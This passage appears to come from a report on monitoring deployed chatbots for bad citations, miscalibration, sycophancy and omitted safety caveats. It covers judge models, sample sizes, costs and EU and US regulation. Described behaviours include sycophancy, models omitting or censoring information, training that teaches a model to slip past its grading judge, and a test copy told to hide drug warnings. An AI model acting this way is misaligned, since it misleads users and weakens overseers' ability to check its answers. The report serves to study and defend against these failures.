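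The models agreed on at least one alleged crime for each of 310 figures born in a group of developed countries. GPT-4o left out an agreed crime for 9 percent of these figures. The models also differed in how they avoided a subject. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused such questions but often left out information, so a monitor that counted only refusals would have missed these omissions.

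Refusals can also make a model look more complete than it is. Noels and colleagues excluded them from the omission rates because a refusal contains no answer to check for omissions. If a model refuses to discuss the people about whom it would otherwise omit the most, its omission rate falls. A developer should publish the refusal rate alongside the omission rate.

The results on omission are weaker than those on refusals. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so one figure changes a model's omission rate for that group by 11 points. Noels and colleagues also did not adjust for answer length, and the three models with the highest omission rates, Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude, wrote shorter answers on average. Newer versions have replaced most of the models.

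Because the 80 percent rule compares models with one another, it can also miss omissions that several of them share. If three of the 14 models leave out an accusation, only 79 percent mention it, so it no longer counts as something an answer should contain. The panel included three Chinese models, and if all three had left out the same accusation against a Chinese official, the study would not have recorded an omission.

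Training data may be one source of shared omissions. Noels and colleagues cite research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, but not when prompted in Traditional Chinese.

A developer can more easily compare a new model with its predecessor by replaying the same conversations with both and having the judge check whether each warning in the old answer appears in the new one. A missing warning suggests an omission but doesn't prove one, since the old answer may have included too many warnings. The comparison can't detect warnings that both versions leave out.

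The developer must record the exact version of each model, because one name can cover several versions. Wu and colleagues' results implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in about 71 percent of trials, but Maier and colleagues found a rate of 45 percent and suspect that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name.

### Planting omissions to test the monitor

If a monitor reports few omissions, the model may rarely omit caveats, or the monitor may be failing to detect the omissions. A developer can test the monitor by deleting required warnings from complete answers and counting how many of the deletions it flags.

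A fact deleted from one part of a clinical note can remain in another. Fox and colleagues found that 32 percent of the facts they mapped in complete notes appeared in more than one place. Their list-first prompt detected 53 percent of the omissions that left no trace of the fact, but only 28 percent of those that left a fragment.

The measured detection rate therefore depends on what the developer plants. If half the real omissions left a fragment behind but the developer planted only complete ones, the monitor would appear to detect 53 percent of omissions when it really detected about 41 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent and a true omission rate of 5 percent, the corrected estimate would then be 3.7 percent.

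Single deletions test the judge but not the monitoring team's ability to notice a pattern. To test that, the developer could instruct a copy of the model to omit interaction warnings for one brand, use it to generate several thousand replayed answers, and mix them with ordinary ones. The team would search for the pattern without being told which brand was affected, or whether any was. No user would see these answers. Success would show only that the team can find patterns like those its colleagues invent, and a pattern that arises by accident in training may look quite different.

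### How many answers does it take?

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in omissions from 5 to 10 percent between two periods. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, using a two-sided test that gives a false alert 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. The number of answers needed in each period is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*F*₁(1 − *F*₁) + *F*₂(1 − *F*₂)] / (*F*₂ − *F*₁)²

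*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the shares of answers that the judge flags in the two periods. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates. As an illustration, the table uses the detection and false-alarm rates from Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes. Rates for a chatbot's answers could be very different.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags at 5% omissions | Flags at 10% omissions | Answers per period |
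|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 5.00% | 10.00% | 430 |
| List-first prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 7.74% | 9.27% | 5,200 |
| Fact-listing pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 3.80% | 4.89% | 5,400 |
| Ordinary scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 6.59% | 6.68% | 1.2 million |

Omissions double in every row, but the ordinary judge's flag rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The pipeline misses three quarters of omissions, yet it can detect the doubling from a few thousand answers because it flags incomplete answers about nine times as often as complete ones. A monitor can therefore reveal a trend across many answers even if it is too weak to show that any single answer is complete.

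This assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant. If the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 3.9 percent, its flags would increase as much as if omissions had doubled. For the ordinary judge, a rise from 6.5 to 6.6 percent would have the same effect. Such changes are likely, since the pipeline's false-alarm rate was 22.4 percent on real commercial notes.

To check the assumption, people would have to confirm about 3,700 complete answers in each period, which would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise in the pipeline's false-alarm rate. If they made no mistakes, they could detect the doubling of omissions directly by reading 430 answers. Real reviewers do make mistakes, and if they caught 30 percent of omissions and wrongly flagged 1 percent of complete answers, they would need to read about 2,300. Paying specialists to read answers may therefore be the better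 choice for a handful of high-risk topics.

The sample sizes apply to each topic or caveat separately and assume independent answers. Testing many caveats also produces false alerts. A developer that tracks 200 caveats should expect about ten alerts per comparison even when nothing has changed. Keeping the chance of any false alert near 5 percent would take a stricter threshold, which would raise the number of answers the pipeline needs from 5,400 to about 14,000.

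### Corrections, complaints and incidents

Some users later learn what an answer left out. The woman in the St John's wort example might return to say that her pharmacist had told her to stop, or complain after becoming pregnant. To use such signals, a developer needs to link each user's conversations, search the later ones for corrections, and combine the results with support messages and incident reports.

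These signals arrive late, and most omissions never produce one. If 2 percent of people who receive an incomplete answer later discover the gap, and a tenth of those mention it to the developer, 500 omissions will produce one report. Someone who becomes pregnant may never connect the pregnancy with a chatbot's answer from three months earlier. The number of reports can rise because of a news story or fall because a complaint button has moved, so it is a poor measure of how common omissions are.

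Reports are more useful for finding gaps in the list of required caveats. If the woman's complaint shows that the list omits the interaction with the contraceptive pill, a pharmacist can add it. The developer can then run the judge on stored answers to similar questions and compare the inclusion rate across brands, user groups and model versions. This check can cover only the conversations the developer has kept.

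## How would the whole programme be run, and who would check it?

A developer could run the checks for all four failures on a single timetable. The table shows an example for a general chatbot, with illustrative sample sizes and thresholds.

| | Citation accuracy | Calibration | Sycophancy | Omitted caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main metric | Share of citations that support their claims | Accuracy of claims at each level of certainty | Share of conversations with undue agreement or praise, by topic | Share of answers missing a required caveat, by topic |
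| Sample | 750 answers with citations | 750 factual answers | 5,000 conversations seeking personal advice | 5,400 answers on each of ten risky topics |
| Source of the correct answer | The page as the model read it | A browsing fact-checker, with specialists checking some claims | People outside the conversation | Specialists' lists |
| How often | Weekly, with a link check on every answer | Weekly | Weekly | Every four weeks |
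| Alarm | Support falls by 5 points | Accuracy of confident claims falls by 5 points | Rate rises by 2 points overall, or 5 on relationships | Omissions double on any topic |
| Known blind spot | Bad sources that do support the claim | Errors that the fact-checker shares with the model | One-sided accounts that nobody can check | Caveats missing from the lists |
| Reported by companies | OpenAI: misstated tool results | OpenAI: factual errors and concealed uncertainty | Anthropic: rates by topic. OpenAI: percentage falls without a base rate | OpenAI: unreported obstacles in tests of agents |
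| Only proposed | Regular support checks on random answers | Accuracy by wording | A regular series with the judge's error rates | Any rate for ordinary chat answers |

The thresholds are large enough that sampling error alone should seldom trigger an alarm. Failure rates also vary for other reasons, so for the weekly metrics it makes sense to wait until a change has lasted two weeks before acting on it. For omissions, a second measurement would take another month, so people should start checking answers as soon as the first one triggers an alarm.

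### Metrics that pull against each other

A developer that optimises one of these metrics can make the answers worse.

| Metric | An easy way to improve it | Read it together with |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a false claim | Make fewer claims | Share of required caveats included |
| Accuracy of confident claims | Hedge almost everything | Share of claims hedged, and how often those are right |
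| Share of answers with a caveat | Add a disclaimer to every answer | Share of answers with an unnecessary warning |
| Sycophancy rate | Disagree with users by default | Share of users' correct statements that the model disputes |

Suppose a new line in the system prompt cuts answers from ten claims to five, and the share of claims that are false stays at 2 percent. If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one false claim falls from 18 to 10 percent, although the model is no more accurate. If answers also include only 60 percent of the required warnings, down from 80 percent, users are probably worse off.

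Contrarian answers can have a similar effect. Suppose users make 1,000 statements, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The old model endorses 60 of the wrong statements and disputes 20 of the right ones. The new model endorses 15 of the wrong statements and disputes 140 of the right ones. Measured sycophancy, the share of wrong statements the model endorses, falls from 20 to 5 percent, but total mistakes rise from 80 to 155.

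Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues named two problems of this kind. One was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to improve their scores on it. The other was the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easiest to get. In this programme, the streetlight effect would probably lead a developer to check links thoroughly and neglect omitted caveats.

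### Why the judge should stay out of training

Training can use a judge's verdicts as a reward, so that the model learns to write answers the judge does not flag. If the same judge also does the monitoring, the model's results will look better than they should.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a failure, and the judge detects 80 of them. Training then removes 70 of the 80 failures the judge detects and none of the 20 it misses. Thirty failures remain, and the judge detects ten of them. Leaving false alarms aside, a developer that still assumed a detection rate of 80 percent would estimate a failure rate of 1.25 percent, when the true rate is 3 percent. The model has improved, but the judge now misses two thirds of the remaining failures. The result would be worse if training also taught the model new kinds of failure the judge could not detect.

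The monitoring team should use a different judge from the one used in training, preferably built on another company's model, and keep the judge's instructions and the human-labelled answers away from the people who train the released model. This separation is never complete, because two judges may share blind spots and a developer that picks the release candidate with the best monitoring score is already optimising for that score. People therefore need to label new answers after each launch to check whether the judge's detection rate has changed.

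### What to do when an alarm goes off

A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who could act on a finding. A developer should answer both questions in advance, including who may withdraw a model.

To check whether a rise in flags reflects more omissions, people can start by reading the flagged answers. With the fact-listing pipeline, about 32 percent of flags are correct when 5 percent of answers have an omission. If flags then rise by almost a third because omissions have doubled, about 50 percent of the flags will be correct. If they rise by the same amount only because the judge is raising more false alarms, the share will fall to about 25 percent. Reading 200 flagged answers is enough to tell 50 percent from 25. It cannot rule out that the judge has become better at detecting omissions, so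 people should also read a random sample of unflagged answers.

To find what caused the rise, the developer can replay the same conversations with recent changes switched off. If one of eight changes is responsible, switching off half of the remaining candidates each time will identify it in three rounds. If no single change explains the rise, the developer has to test combinations, which seem to have caused the problem with GPT-4o.

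**Patching the system prompt** is the quickest repair, and OpenAI used it on GPT-4o before withdrawing the update. A line telling the model to mention drug interactions might restore the warning about the contraceptive pill, but it might also add irrelevant warnings to other answers. The developer should replay conversations with the patch and check for all four failures before relying on it.

If the patch fails or the harm is serious, the developer can roll back to the previous version, but only if the old model, its system prompt and its tools are still ready to run. A rollback removes the new version's improvements, so the decision is harder when the new model is more accurate but omits more warnings.

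Fixing the model does not help the woman who has already read that St John's wort is safe, so the developer could put a notice in her old chat explaining that the herb can stop the pill from working. Because the judge misses most omissions, it would be safer to notify everyone who had asked about the herb than only those whose answers were flagged. Some would already have had the warning, but reading it twice does little harm.

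Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, lists as an open question how OpenAI informed users after the GPT-4o rollback. It also notes that by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. In August, OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, but outsiders still could not check them.

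### What it would cost

The estimate below covers four weeks of the programme. It assumes $0.02 for an ordinary judge call, $0.05 for a fact-check that needs a web search, and $0.45 for an omission check, which is what Fox and colleagues' pipeline cost per clinical note. Trained reviewers cost $50 an hour, and specialists such as pharmacists cost $150.

| Failure | Judge's work | Judge cost | People's work | Cost of people |
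|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 36,000 citations | $720 | 300 citations, 50 reviewer hours | $2,500 |
| Calibration | 30,000 claims | $1,500 | 600 claims, 100 specialist hours | $15,000 |
| Sycophancy | 20,000 conversations | $400 | 500 conversations, 50 reviewer hours | $2,500 |
| Omitted caveats | 54,000 answers | $24,300 | 4,300 answers, 717 specialist hours | $107,500 |

The estimated total cost is about $154,000 every four weeks, or $2 million a year. Paid human work accounts for 83 percent of it and checking for omitted caveats for 85 percent; these shares overlap. The estimate leaves out engineers' salaries, the cost of writing the lists and any second reading to settle disagreements.

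The total cost depends most on the assumption that a specialist needs ten minutes per answer. At 20 minutes, the total would rise by 70 percent. Having specialists read their sample every 12 weeks instead of every four would nearly halve it. Replacing Fox and colleagues' pipeline with their list-first prompt, a judge that costs about a tenth as much, would reduce it by only 14 percent.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford two million dollars a year. That could be too expensive for a small firm that builds a pharmacy chatbot on someone else's model, although that firm might need to cover only one or two topics.

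### What practitioners told NIST

Cost was one of many obstacles that practitioners described to NIST. *NIST AI 800-4*, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and, in the largest, 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds.

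- *Functionality* monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended.
- *Operational* monitoring covers the reliability of the service.
- *Human factors* monitoring covers the quality and transparency of what people receive.
- *Security* monitoring looks for attacks and misuse.
- *Compliance* monitoring checks the system against laws and other rules.
- *Large-scale impacts* monitoring looks at wider effects on people's lives.

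The four failures fall mainly under functionality and human factors. Workshop participants listed sycophancy among the manipulative design patterns they did not know how to monitor. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the topic.

Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and few reliable sets of correct answers. Some blamed competition, describing a culture of moving fast even where mistakes are dangerous, and one doubted that customers would pay for monitoring. Others had trouble hiring qualified staff. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

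The NIST report collects opinions and tests no monitoring method. Its quotations come from notes rather than recordings, and its literature search ended in June 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published most of their measurements from production traffic. Those publications show that large companies can overcome some of the obstacles, but do not set a common standard.

### The case for outside checks

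A company that monitors itself chooses the sample, the judge, the denominator and which results to publish. Even an honest team could prefer the choices that make its model look better. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

An outside auditor could check a sample of answers instead of repeating the whole programme. Suppose a company reports that 5 percent of its answers on herbal remedies omit a required warning. The auditor draws 400 answers at random from the same traffic, and its own pharmacists find omissions in 36 of them, or 9 percent. The margin of error is about 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor could also plant omissions to see how many the company's judge detects.

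Privacy is the most serious reason for companies to resist. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. An auditor could instead work inside the company's systems and take away only counts. The auditor's pharmacists would still have to read some conversations, so users would need to have agreed to that. Public chats such as WildChat avoid the problem but are a poor substitute for recent traffic.

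Security is a stronger objection to publishing details than to allowing an audit. Someone who knew exactly how a judge worked could write text to mislead it, and a company may want to protect trade secrets about its model. An auditor can keep the judge's workings and the trade secrets confidential. Publishing the error rates of a judge that looks for missing drug warnings would give an attacker little help.

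Companies can game any fixed test, so the auditor should keep part of its list of required caveats secret and replace that part regularly. The auditor also has to repeat the audit after major updates, because an audit of a replaced model is weak evidence about the current one. A workshop participant described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events".

Governments could collect some of the evidence themselves. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* for linking data on how people use AI with records of incidents and effects. For example, a medicines regulator might compare reports of contraceptive failure with what popular chatbots tell people about St John's wort. The comparison could identify a warning worth checking, though it would be hard to prove that a chatbot caused any one pregnancy.

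### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires *post-market monitoring* of high-risk AI systems, meaning monitoring after they go on sale. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, postponed the rules that define and govern these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Providers must base their monitoring on a written plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it.

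Sources describe the dates differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies those products as high-risk does not apply until August 2028, so the duty probably has little practical effect on them before then.

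The AI Act's high-risk rules may never cover an ordinary chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes law enforcement, migration and access to essential services among its examples of high-risk uses, but not general questions about health. The rules could apply to a company that sold a chatbot for one of the listed uses.

The amendments strengthen outside checks. The EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. It can order a company to give it access to a system and can appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses. But these powers are for enforcing the Act, so they do not create a duty to count omitted caveats.

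In the United States, the pressure comes mainly from consumer protection law. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) gives 16 January 2026 as the deadline for committing to changes. The Attorneys General (2025) define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user. That definition could cover an irrelevant citation, an overconfident claim or a missing warning, as well as flattery.

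The attorneys general wrote in their letter that companies remain responsible for monitoring and correcting harmful outputs after release. They asked for independent audits, recall procedures, public incident logs, published complaint statistics and direct notices to users exposed to harmful answers. They also suggested that companies respond to high-risk outputs within 24 hours. The letter sets out their view of existing state laws and does not itself create a legal duty.

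On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many rivals lack. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). If these cases reach judgment, the rulings may clarify what state law requires of a chatbot's developer.

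The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating AI labs. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the inquiry became public a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). None of these steps requires companies to measure any of the four failures.

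Investigations of this kind could even discourage monitoring, because a company that counts the warnings its model omits creates records that a regulator can demand. Rao and colleagues cite research identifying legal exposure as a reason for withholding data. A clear duty to monitor would weaken the incentive to avoid measuring, because failing to measure would also carry a legal risk.
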